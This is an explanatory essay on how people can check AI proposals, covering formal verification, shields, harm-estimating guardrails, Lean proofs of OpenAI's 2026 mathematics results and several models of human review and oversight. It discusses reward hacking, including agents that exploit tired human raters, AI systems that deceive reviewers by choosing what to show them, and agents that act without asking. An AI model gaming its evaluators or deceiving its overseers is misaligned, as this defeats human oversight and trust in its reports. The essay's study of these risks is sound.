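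Suppose the hospital requires that its recovery unit never has more patients than beds. Nobody can check this from a timetable alone, because it gives the start of each operation but not how long each patient will take to wake up. Given a world model with a range of recovery times for each kind of operation, a verifier might prove that a timetable has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of overfilling the unit. The proof does not depend on how the AI arrived at the timetable, so it can hold even if nobody understands the AI.

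Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can provide this much assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But that holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers might start driving more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. The team grades verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Reaching those levels takes a great deal of specialist work, even for fairly simple properties of software, and the team hopes AI will take over much of it.

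A guarantee covers only what the specification mentions, and it is only as reliable as the world model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error each working day, a policy proved safe for a year of 250 working days has at least about a 78% chance of being safe in the real world. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a simpler specification for when they don't.

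Engineers routinely write specifications for drones and other robots, such as a rule that they stay within a safe region. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because the harm depends on many facts about the person who follows the advice, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has taken up this agenda in its Safeguarded AI programme, and Dalrymple wrote the programme thesis.

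### Shielding

Engineers can compute a guarantee of this kind in full for a small, well-understood setting, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) showed. They start with a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment, and compute the states from which a system can stay safe whatever the environment does within that model. A component called a shield then blocks any action that might take the system out of those states. The shield can either give the system a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the system choose and replace only unsafe choices.

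The calculation has to look ahead because a system can be doomed before it breaks any rule, like a car travelling at full speed a metre from a wall. It begins with W₀, the set of all states that meet the requirement, and then shrinks the set repeatedly:

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ that have at least one action whose possible results all lie in Wᵢ.

When a round removes nothing, the remaining states are the safe ones.

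Suppose a recovery unit has six beds, every operation lasts two hours, and nobody can stop an operation midway. At the start of each hour, the scheduler decides how many new operations to begin. Let b be the number of occupied beds and o the number of operations halfway through. The model includes the cautious assumption that patients may stay in recovery indefinitely.

W₀ contains every state with b ≤ 6. The first round removes the states with b + o > 6, because the patients halfway through surgery will need beds in an hour whatever the scheduler does. The second round removes nothing, because in every remaining state there will be enough beds if the scheduler starts no new operations. The safe states are therefore those with b + o ≤ 6.

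Now suppose there are three patients in recovery and two operations halfway through. If the scheduler begins two more, there will be five patients in recovery an hour later, which breaks no rule. But another hour later there could be seven patients for six beds, and by then nobody can prevent it. The shield therefore lets the scheduler begin at most one operation.

That may be too cautious. If the model instead assumes that at least one patient leaves recovery every hour, before the next patients arrive, the same calculation lets the scheduler begin three operations. The hospital gains two operations but depends on a stronger assumption. If the wards are full and nobody leaves recovery for two hours, eight patients will need six beds. Neither version accounts for an emergency patient sent down from a ward.

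Size is the main obstacle. A model that tracks eighty patients, each at one of five stages, has 5⁸⁰ states, a 56-digit number. Engineers can group similar states together, but someone must then show that the grouping hides nothing dangerous. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists shields among the safeguards for AI systems that use software tools, along with permission gates and isolated environments. Nobody has a usable list of states for a system that browses the web and sends email, so a shield there is unlikely to come with the guarantee it has in the recovery unit.

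### Search with an automatic evaluator

A shield keeps a system from doing harm, but an automatic check can also guide a search for better solutions. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses one to search for computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores any candidate program. Google's Gemini language models read some of the earlier programs with their scores and propose changes. AlphaEvolve runs the evaluator on each new program, so nobody has to read the thousands of candidates produced along the way. It stores the promising ones in a database and draws examples from it for the next round.

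In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues report a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, so applying it recursively to 4 × 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. Anyone can verify that the new method works for all such matrices by expanding its formulas and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication.

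AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. Some machines run out of memory while they still have spare processor capacity, or the other way round. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that ranks machines for each job by comparing the processor time and memory the job needs with what each machine has free. According to Novikov and colleagues, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

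Before deploying the formula, Google's engineers tested it in a simulator on records of past workloads, including recent ones that the search for the formula had not used. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. The team preferred a formula, which engineers could read and debug, to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

The evidence for this formula differs in kind from the evidence for the matrix method. A simulator shows how a formula would have done on past workloads, but a long search might find one that does well only because of something the simulator leaves out. That would be another example of reward hacking. The engineers' extra tests were a sensible response, and a bad formula would mostly have wasted computing time.

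### What a proof checker checks

By 2026 language models were producing proofs of open problems in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model settled a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post by noze.

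In August OpenAI relied much more on machine checking. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results from an internal version of its Astra model in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost customers about $2,000. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. As noze points out, someone checking that translation has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

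In Lean, a theorem is an exact formal statement. A small program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes that statement, with each step following by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A mathematician who trusts the kernel and the axioms needs to understand only the theorem's statement, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* explains.

The kernel cannot check whether the statement is the one its author meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unsolved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might write it as "for every even number n greater than 2, there are numbers p and q such that, if p and q are prime, then p + q = n". This version looks right but is trivial to prove. If p and q are both 4, the condition that they are prime is false, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is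 false. Lean would accept a correct proof of a few lines, but that proof would not settle Goldbach's conjecture.

Definitions can cause the same trouble. Lean's main mathematical library sets 1/0 equal to 0, which is convenient for writing proofs but can make a careless statement true for the wrong reason. So people still have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

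### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%.

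About 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation. The rest had only written proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

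Errors can spread because the manuscripts build on one another. One claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, this claim depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who works on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area of number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean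 proofs first.

Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues report that nobody had done this for these results by 10 October. The comparison should be quick in some cases. For example, one of the most striking results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a misstatement. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check.

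In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the flow of fluids, and released a paper with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). The Lean version often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the paper, and the team gives an estimate in Lemma 8.6 as an example. So the kernel's check of the Lean proof does not show that the written proof is correct.

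This probably doesn't invalidate the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians who want to understand the solution may be studying an argument that no machine has checked.

Full review will take much longer than the searches did. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results usually need months or years of expert scrutiny. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the institute called the problem "apparently" solved and that its rules provide for a long evaluation. Melissa Lee of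 Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

### A guardrail that estimates harm

Few proposals outside mathematics and software come with a proof. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, would use a second AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action leads to harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues call this system Scientist AI and describe it as non-agentic, meaning that it pursues no goals in the world and only answers questions. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories.

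Suppose there are three theories about how staff would cope with the plan without fixed rooms. The first has a 90% chance of being right and implies a 0.1% risk of serious harm in the first week. The second has a 9% chance and implies a 1% risk, and the third has a 1% chance and implies a 50% risk. The overall risk is then

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0068,

or about 0.7%, and most of it comes from the least likely theory. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail would allow the plan.

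A more cautious guardrail would judge a plan by the worst theory that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) explores this approach, deriving limits on the risk by searching for theories that are both cautious and plausible. If a 1% chance counts as plausible, such a guardrail would treat the risk as 50% and block the plan. It would probably block many good novel proposals too, since plausible theories tend to disagree most about things nobody has tried.

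The approach rests on several assumptions. The system has to consider a theory close to the truth and give it enough weight to affect the answer. Exact calculation over all theories is generally impractical, so a neural network has to approximate it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computation, but a network can assign high probability to wrong answers in new situations. People have to define harm well enough to ask about it, and training must not produce a guardrail with goals of its own.

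A limit on the risk of each action also does little to stop risks from adding up. If a system takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9% risk of harm, every action passes a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one does harm is about 60%. The hospital would need a limit on the total risk as well.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

All these methods assume that people or machines can check a solution more easily than they can find one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a solution to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. Computer science makes this idea precise with the class NP, which contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in the sense that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One such problem, 3-SAT, is to assign "true" or "false" to a set of variables so that every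 one of a list of short conditions holds. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, but checking one only requires going through the list. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

The size of the gap between checking a solution and finding one is also in dispute. The exponential time hypothesis holds that the time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the hypothesis. The model found the argument on 16 October and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*. Three specialists, including two who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, are leading the review. If the result holds up, the gap is smaller than most experts thought, but it could still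 be enormous.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to generalising from such problems in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). The problems in NP are by definition the ones with quick checks, so we can learn little from them about problems outside NP. For example, it takes one line to write a program that runs forever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. In scheduling, a less extreme case, a computer can quickly check that a timetable keeps total delay under an hour, but it might have to rule out every other timetable to check that none is better.

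In a reply, Paul Christiano agreed that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one, but said that most people believe it is easier because of everyday experience, not because of the complexity class NP. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it, and buyers can tell that a machine is useful without being able to design it. He thought these cases were more relevant to delegating work to AI because people already delegate in cases like them.

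Christiano's examples are good evidence that checking is often easier, but they involve human work, and most authors don't search through millions of drafts for one that will get past the reviewer. A commenter on an early draft of Dalrymple's plan pointed out that a system capable of finding a policy that meets a formal requirement also puts adversarial pressure on that requirement. As with the approval-directed scheduler, the top-ranked proposal may be one that the check scores too highly.

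Recent results in mathematics suggest that it matters a great deal who does the checking. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. Formalisation may not always be that quick. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, which introduces a set of 68 open problems for testing AI systems, warns that formalising a breakthrough is essentially a separate project and may take enormous effort. But when experts have to do the checking themselves, they may need months to review a result that the model finds in a few hours.

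### What the specification leaves out

A check can be quick and correct and still test for the wrong thing. Andrew Dickson raised this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that a proof gives certainty about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as those symbols describe it accurately. He thought nothing close to a strong guarantee was possible for the threats that worry people most, because the world is too complicated to model and the necessary data is too hard to collect.

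Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as one example, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. An engineer might well prove that a machine never produces any sequence on a list, but the list will miss a dangerous sequence that nobody has thought of. To prove that the machine never makes anything dangerous, the engineer would need a model of how every possible sequence affects the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues say that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

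They reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so experts can examine them. This is a fair answer to someone who would rely on testing alone, but it is less reassuring if people come to trust a proof more than its assumptions justify.

A more practical answer is to write specifications that are stricter than they need to be. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the early draft of his plan, Dalrymple (who writes as davidad) looks for a formal property that limits some of the most important harms and guarantees a minimum of good outcomes, rather than trying to define everything people want. He compares this to the way laws draw clear lines around certain harms. The hospital could require two spare recovery beds at all times without having to predict every reason it might need them. This would rule out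 some good timetables, but it would also protect against some problems nobody had foreseen.

It also helps if a system can satisfy a requirement completely. A scheduler that has to minimise waiting times always gains by shortening them further, and may cut follow-up appointments to do it, as the English hospital did with its eye patients. If the requirement is that nobody waits more than twelve weeks, the scheduler gains nothing by shortening waits further once it meets that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on bounded specifications for this reason. But the scheduler might still cut follow-ups to reach twelve weeks, so somebody has to notice that the specification omits them.

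To find gaps in a specification, davidad suggests using AI systems to search for outcomes that satisfy it but that people would strongly dislike. The theatre manager might never think to write a rule about recovery beds. If the software shows her a timetable that passes every test but overfills the recovery unit, she will see what is missing and can add a rule. This works only for problems she can recognise when she sees them.

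She also has to be able to read the specification. One objection davidad considers is that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He responds that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase. He also hopes that good specifications will be surprisingly short and that AI assistants can help explain them, though he warns that reading an assistant's summary is no substitute for understanding the specification.

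## The case for a human decision on every consequential proposal

Supporters of human review also want a person to look at each important proposal, because specifications leave things out. The theatre manager might know that the hospital's only children's anaesthetist has a dying parent and could leave at an hour's notice. No rule about staff hours covers this, and a new rule would probably be out of date by the time somebody added it.

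There is also a more general reason to have a person present while a system works. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers design AI agents to carry out many kinds of task without step-by-step instructions. Nobody can list beforehand everything such an agent might do or every way it might fail, and testing long sequences of steps costs much more than testing single answers.

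Somebody also has to answer for the outcome. If a patient asks why her operation went ahead when intensive care was full, the manager who approved the timetable can explain the decision, and the hospital can hold the manager accountable for it. That is fair only if the manager had the time and authority to refuse.

Pausing for review before an irreversible step also keeps options open. Suppose the AI proposes ending the lease on a surgical robot. There is a 90% chance that the hospital no longer needs the robot and saves £10,000. There is a 10% chance that it does need it and loses £200,000, because the supplier has leased the robot to someone else. Acting at once loses £11,000 on average. If review costs £500, and the manager stops 60% of bad proposals and no good ones, the hospital gains £500 on average instead, an improvement of £11,500. If the supplier would reinstate the lease, a mistake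 would cost only £10,000. Acting at once would then gain £8,000 on average, and review would add only £100 to this.

### Schulman's quiz

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a demanding form of human review in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023). He imagined a future in which AI systems do what their developers intend and outperform people at nearly every job. Companies run by AI could make decisions faster than companies run by people, so companies would face strong economic pressure to hand more decisions to AI. Armies and governments might face similar pressure.

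His answer was to build AI systems that limit their own autonomy. Before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone, the AI would have to ask a person for approval. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "OK", so the AI might have to teach her the background and perhaps quiz her.

For the plan without fixed rooms, the AI might explain how a shared queue works and then ask the manager what happens at three o'clock if two long operations overrun. A quiz like this would catch a manager who hadn't been paying attention, but it would do less to expose a misleading lesson. If the AI never mentioned that patients might meet their surgeon only minutes before the operation, she could get every question right and still not know this. The hospital could have a nurse or an anaesthetist write some of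 the questions, which would help reveal any omissions they thought to ask about.

Schulman called the idea deeply flawed. People would be under a lot of pressure to drop it because it slows things down. If each lesson and quiz takes half an hour, twenty consequential proposals a day will take somebody ten hours. He was more worried about regulators, who would face pressure to stop AI systems from doing things they should be allowed to do. He said the New York subway, for example, still had conductors because their union had lobbied for them. If every occupation won similar protection, people would lose many of the benefits of AI.

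Both problems depend on what counts as consequential. A narrow definition saves time but lets important decisions go ahead without human approval, while a broad one gives each occupation an argument for keeping its work. Schulman thought developers could start practising on easy cases right away. For example, an assistant that asks before it spends money or gives a password to another website offers some protection against phishing.

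### What control and oversight require of a reviewer

Control and oversight make different demands on a reviewer, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for operational measures that prevent failures, taken before or while a system acts. Oversight either sets policy or happens afterwards, and it detects failures, repairs the damage and gives people reasons to prevent the next one. A manager who must sign a timetable before it goes out exercises control, while a committee that studies last month's cancellations exercises oversight. Someone who watches the theatres during the day and steps in when necessary is overseeing them, but she needs some means of control to prevent failures.

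To exercise control, the manager has to reach a sound judgment before the deadline. She needs training, time to concentrate, explanations she can follow and no reason to fear refusing. The committee has more time, but it must be able to recognise a failure in the records, and somebody must be able to undo or limit the damage. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment the next day, but a hospital can't reverse an operation.

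Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight also requires understanding the system well enough to detect its failures. Adding reviewers helps if the problem is human error, but not if none of them knows what to look for. Suppose a manager misses 30% of bad timetables because she is sometimes careless, and a colleague independently misses 30%. Together they miss only 9%. If they both miss the same 30% because neither has ever seen a day without fixed rooms, the second reviewer adds nothing.

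In some settings, people can't usefully review actions as they happen. A fuel injector works too fast, and changes to complex software are often hard to judge because even the developers don't know everything the changes will do. Tests or formal proofs may help with software, but watching the changes as they happen does not. Some organisations employ a person to approve what a computer has already decided, but give no weight to her judgment.

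Manheim and Homewood don't accept a human in the loop as evidence of meaningful supervision. They want whoever deploys a system to document which risk the person addresses, what she does, what has to be true for this to work and how it could fail. These answers can change with how the system is used, even if the system itself stays the same. A driverless car might respond to a fault by pulling over and waiting for instructions, on the assumption that someone inside will notice. That assumption would be false if the operator started using the car for deliveries with no one inside.

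### The Oversight Game

Under Schulman's proposal, the AI has to recognise when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an AI and a person. At each step, a fixed, already trained system proposes an action. The AI player chooses whether to act on the proposal or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust it or check. The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she checks. Overman and Bayati deliberately gave her no way to override an AI that acts without asking, because they wanted to study what would lead an AI to defer voluntarily.

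Their main theorem gives conditions under which an AI that gains by acting instead of asking cannot leave the person worse off. It relies on two assumptions. One is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes its behaviour and the other does not, the change in that player's value equals the change in Φ. The players' values can then be written as

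V(AI) = Φ + U(AI) and V(person) = Φ + U(person),

where U(AI) depends only on the person's behaviour and U(person) depends only on the AI's. The other assumption, which Overman and Bayati call "ask-burden", is that U(person) never falls when the AI switches from asking to acting.

Suppose an AI scheduler gains 2 units of value when it stops asking the manager about day-case timetables. Φ must have risen by 2, because U(AI) doesn't depend on what the AI does. If the manager also saves effort worth 1, she gains 3 in total. But if the questions had been worth 5 to her on balance, because they kept her in practice, losing them would leave her 3 worse off, even though the AI gained. The ask-burden assumption rules this case out.

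These conditions are demanding. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, but then anything that benefits the AI benefits the person by definition, and the theorem adds little. The shared reward that Overman and Bayati use in their experiments subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and checking. Someone therefore has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, and supporters of human review want a person to decide because such specifications leave things out.

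A weaker guarantee holds if the players' rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward stays within κ of a shared reward at every step, then switching from asking to acting in one situation, when this benefits the AI, can reduce the person's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ sets how much later rewards count, as in the equations for MONA. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 400κ, so a small difference at each step could allow a large loss over a long task.

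In one experiment, Overman and Bayati trained a system to cross a grid and then put lava on its usual route. The simulated person couldn't plan a better route, and when called on to intervene, she made a random move that avoided the lava. After training, the two reached the goal without entering the lava, and each intervened about 28% of the time.

A more realistic experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates software tools. In one, it has to give guests access to a smart lock without clear instructions on who the guests are or how long their access should last. The AI learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. However, a language model played the person, and checking a risky step always prevented a violation. The experiment shows that two models can learn when to consult each other, but not whether a human reviewer would make the right decision once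 asked.

### Decision points for long tasks

If an agent takes 200 steps and a person spends a minute reviewing each one, the review takes more than three hours. In May 2026, researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. The guidance on agents that accompanies their consensus accepts that people cannot approve every action in tasks this long. It calls instead for human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help them.

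The robot lease shows why reversibility belongs on the list. A hospital could let the AI move a meeting without asking but require a human decision before it ends a lease or texts 400 patients new dates.

The Singapore guidance would also relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This saves attention for the cases that need it, but a good record is evidence mainly about similar conditions, as with the self-driving car's million miles. The manager can infer very little about a plan without fixed rooms from five hundred day-case timetables that had no serious mistakes. A novel proposal should probably go to a human for a decision even when the agent is allowed to handle routine ones alone.

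### Making reviewers give their reasons

Placing decision points carefully helps only if the reviewer can still judge the proposals she receives. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI weakens the attention and skill that supervision needs. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. A manager who has approved AI timetables for two years may find it hard to write one herself. If so, the ask-burden assumption could fail in ordinary use, because answering some of the questions that take up her time also keeps her competent.

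Mitchell and colleagues would therefore deliberately make some approvals harder. When the stakes are high, the software would prompt the reviewer to state the assumption behind her approval, or the evidence that would change her mind. For the plan without fixed rooms, the manager might write that it works only if a suitable surgeon is free within fifteen minutes of a room opening. The hospital can check this against last year's records before trying the plan, and if the plan goes wrong, it has a specific assumption to examine.

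They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgment. This works better for familiar choices than for novel ones. The manager can decide for herself which patient should go first on Tuesday, but she can't record an opinion about a plan that has never occurred to her. She could still write down what any new plan would have to achieve.

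Another suggestion is to plant known errors among the proposals. If the manager misses six out of twenty, she may need a break, a different task or more training. But somebody has to think of an error before planting it, so her score is a poor guide to errors that nobody at the hospital would recognise.

These checks matter for training as well as the decision at hand. If a developer trains an agent on approvals, and a tired reviewer accepts whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write smooth summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as reward hacking in which the system exploits the human rater. They would audit approvals against independent measures of review quality.

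Mitchell and colleagues base their proposals on research about other kinds of automation, and they call for more work to evaluate the proposals on agents. Reviewers may resent the extra work, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes. Asking for reasons also takes time, and if a hospital did it for every routine timetable, reviewers would probably paste in the same sentence each time.

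### Whether people can check a superior planner

Even a rested, well-trained reviewer may be unable to recognise a bad plan if the planner knows much more than she does. Yudkowsky makes this argument about systems that are smarter than people in their area of work, in an essay on the MIRI website last updated in May 2025.

He begins with the search for a plan, in which such a system considers options that people would not think of and more possibilities than they can check mentally. The plan it selects then affects the real world, which nobody fully understands, so people can't establish by inspecting the plan whether its consequences will be good. A plan that people couldn't have made themselves must also draw on something they didn't know, even if only that this sequence of actions leads to this result. Without that knowledge, they can't work out everything else the plan will do. A system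 that understands its own situation can also deceive people by choosing what to show them.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. If you showed the design to people in the thirteenth century, they would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physical laws they didn't know. Switching it on would give them good evidence that it cools a room, but would not reveal every consequence. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants for decades before chemists realised in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

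Letting an AI system write plans and leaving people to carry them out may be less safe than it seems, because if people do what a plan says, the system is already acting through them. A defender of plan-writing systems can reply that a program searching for plans that would work if followed need not consider how a plan affects its reader. That reply is weaker once developers start correcting the program. If they penalise plans that look manipulative, they favour plans that readers accept, including manipulative ones that readers fail to recognise.

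Review is still useful when a manager can't trace every consequence of a plan. She may find one fatal flaw, and she can refuse any plan she doesn't understand, as Schulman's quiz would require. Yudkowsky answers that refusing such plans gives up the system's advantage. He thinks an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than people in that area. He concludes that people can't check any plan powerful enough to be a "pivotal act", his term for the kind of step that would save the world from dangerous AI.

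In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that AI will eventually be far more capable than people, and that people would have very little chance of keeping control over extremely powerful systems with the wrong goals. He disagrees mainly about earlier systems, which he expects to speed up research, including AI safety research, before they become catastrophically dangerous.

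He calls the claim that people couldn't verify such contributions "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing, as in his reply to Wentworth, that checking is much easier than producing in practice. He also rejects the premise that safety requires a pivotal act, because many smaller contributions could reduce the danger and people could judge each one separately. He is not convinced that AI systems will understand many things that people don't. They might know roughly what people know, slightly better, or they might understand less but think much faster. Much of their scientific knowledge might also come from reasoning and experiment that human scientists would recognise.

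Yudkowsky's argument requires a large gap in knowledge when people depend on the plan, while Christiano's reply requires useful systems to arrive before the gap is that large. They also disagree about how far experience with human research applies to AI. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later blog post, identifies the ease of checking as the main difference. Its author guesses that Christiano considers checking generally easy, and finds that adopting this belief alone would bring the author's view of AI mostly into line with Christiano's.

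OpenAI's 722 manuscripts offer some support to each side. Mathematicians can follow a proof they would never have found, as Christiano would expect, but reviewing it takes them far longer than the search took the model. They also have an advantage over the theatre manager, because everything that makes a proof right or wrong is on the page. The plan without fixed rooms could be perfectly clear and still fail because of something about the hospital that neither she nor the AI knew.

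## The case for letting systems act and judging them by results

If nobody at the hospital can tell whether the plan without fixed rooms will work, the hospital could try it and find out. People who favour judging systems by results would apply this approach to much more than timetables. They would let an AI act, measure what happens and train it on the measurements, so that a good idea can succeed even if every expert would have turned it down.

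### Why an expert's rating can hold a system back

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set out the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Developers often train language models on experts' ratings of answers or proposed actions. Experts rate a proposal before anyone has acted on it, so their ratings reflect what they expect to happen. Training on these ratings doesn't encourage a system to adopt strategies that the experts undervalue. Silver and Sutton also think the most valuable discoveries, such as new theorems and technologies, lie beyond what people now understand. They conclude that a system meant to make such discoveries needs "grounded" rewards, which come from the measured consequences of its actions.

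Suppose the theatre manager would rate a familiar template 7 out of 10 and the plan without fixed rooms 4, but operations start an average of 20 minutes late under the template and 12 under the plan. A scheduler trained on her ratings learns to propose the template, and further training only makes it do so more reliably. One trained on delays learns to propose the plan, provided it tries the plan at least once.

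A grounded reward can still come from a person. Silver and Sutton compare an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it with someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. Both people give opinions, but only the eater's depends on how the cake turned out.

Systems trained on human judgment are limited to what experts can recognise as good, which may be well beyond what those experts could think of themselves. Silver and Sutton therefore overstate their case when they say such systems cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. But some plans have to be tried before anyone can see their advantages.

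### Rewards that change with the user's wishes

A scheduler that cares only about delay will neglect everything else. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward that combines many measurements and adapts to what the user wants. For someone who asks to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. In a simple version with measurements s₁, …, sₙ, the reward is

R = w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ,

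where the weights w₁, …, wₙ say how much each measurement counts. The agent learns whatever behaviour makes R largest. A second, slower process adjusts the weights so that the user becomes more satisfied with that behaviour. If patients complained that they had hardly met their surgeon, it might give more weight to the time before each operation. In this way a small amount of human feedback could guide a great deal of learning by trial and error.

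Silver and Sutton accept that such agents bring new risks. People have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts alone for months, and they may find it harder to interpret an agent that does not reason as people do. But Silver and Sutton also claim some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adjust when equipment fails or a pandemic changes its surroundings, and it might notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it. People can also correct a bad reward gradually. If a system were told to make as many paperclips as possible, they could change its reward when they became concerned, before it used up the Earth's resources. Finally, real-world trials take time, even for a drug designed by AI, and this may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

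The last of these benefits depends on the kind of work. A trial of new software may take seconds. Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan with learned models of the world, which would let the agents do more between real trials. Gradual correction works only if people notice the harm while they can still reverse it, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this approach offers no guarantee.

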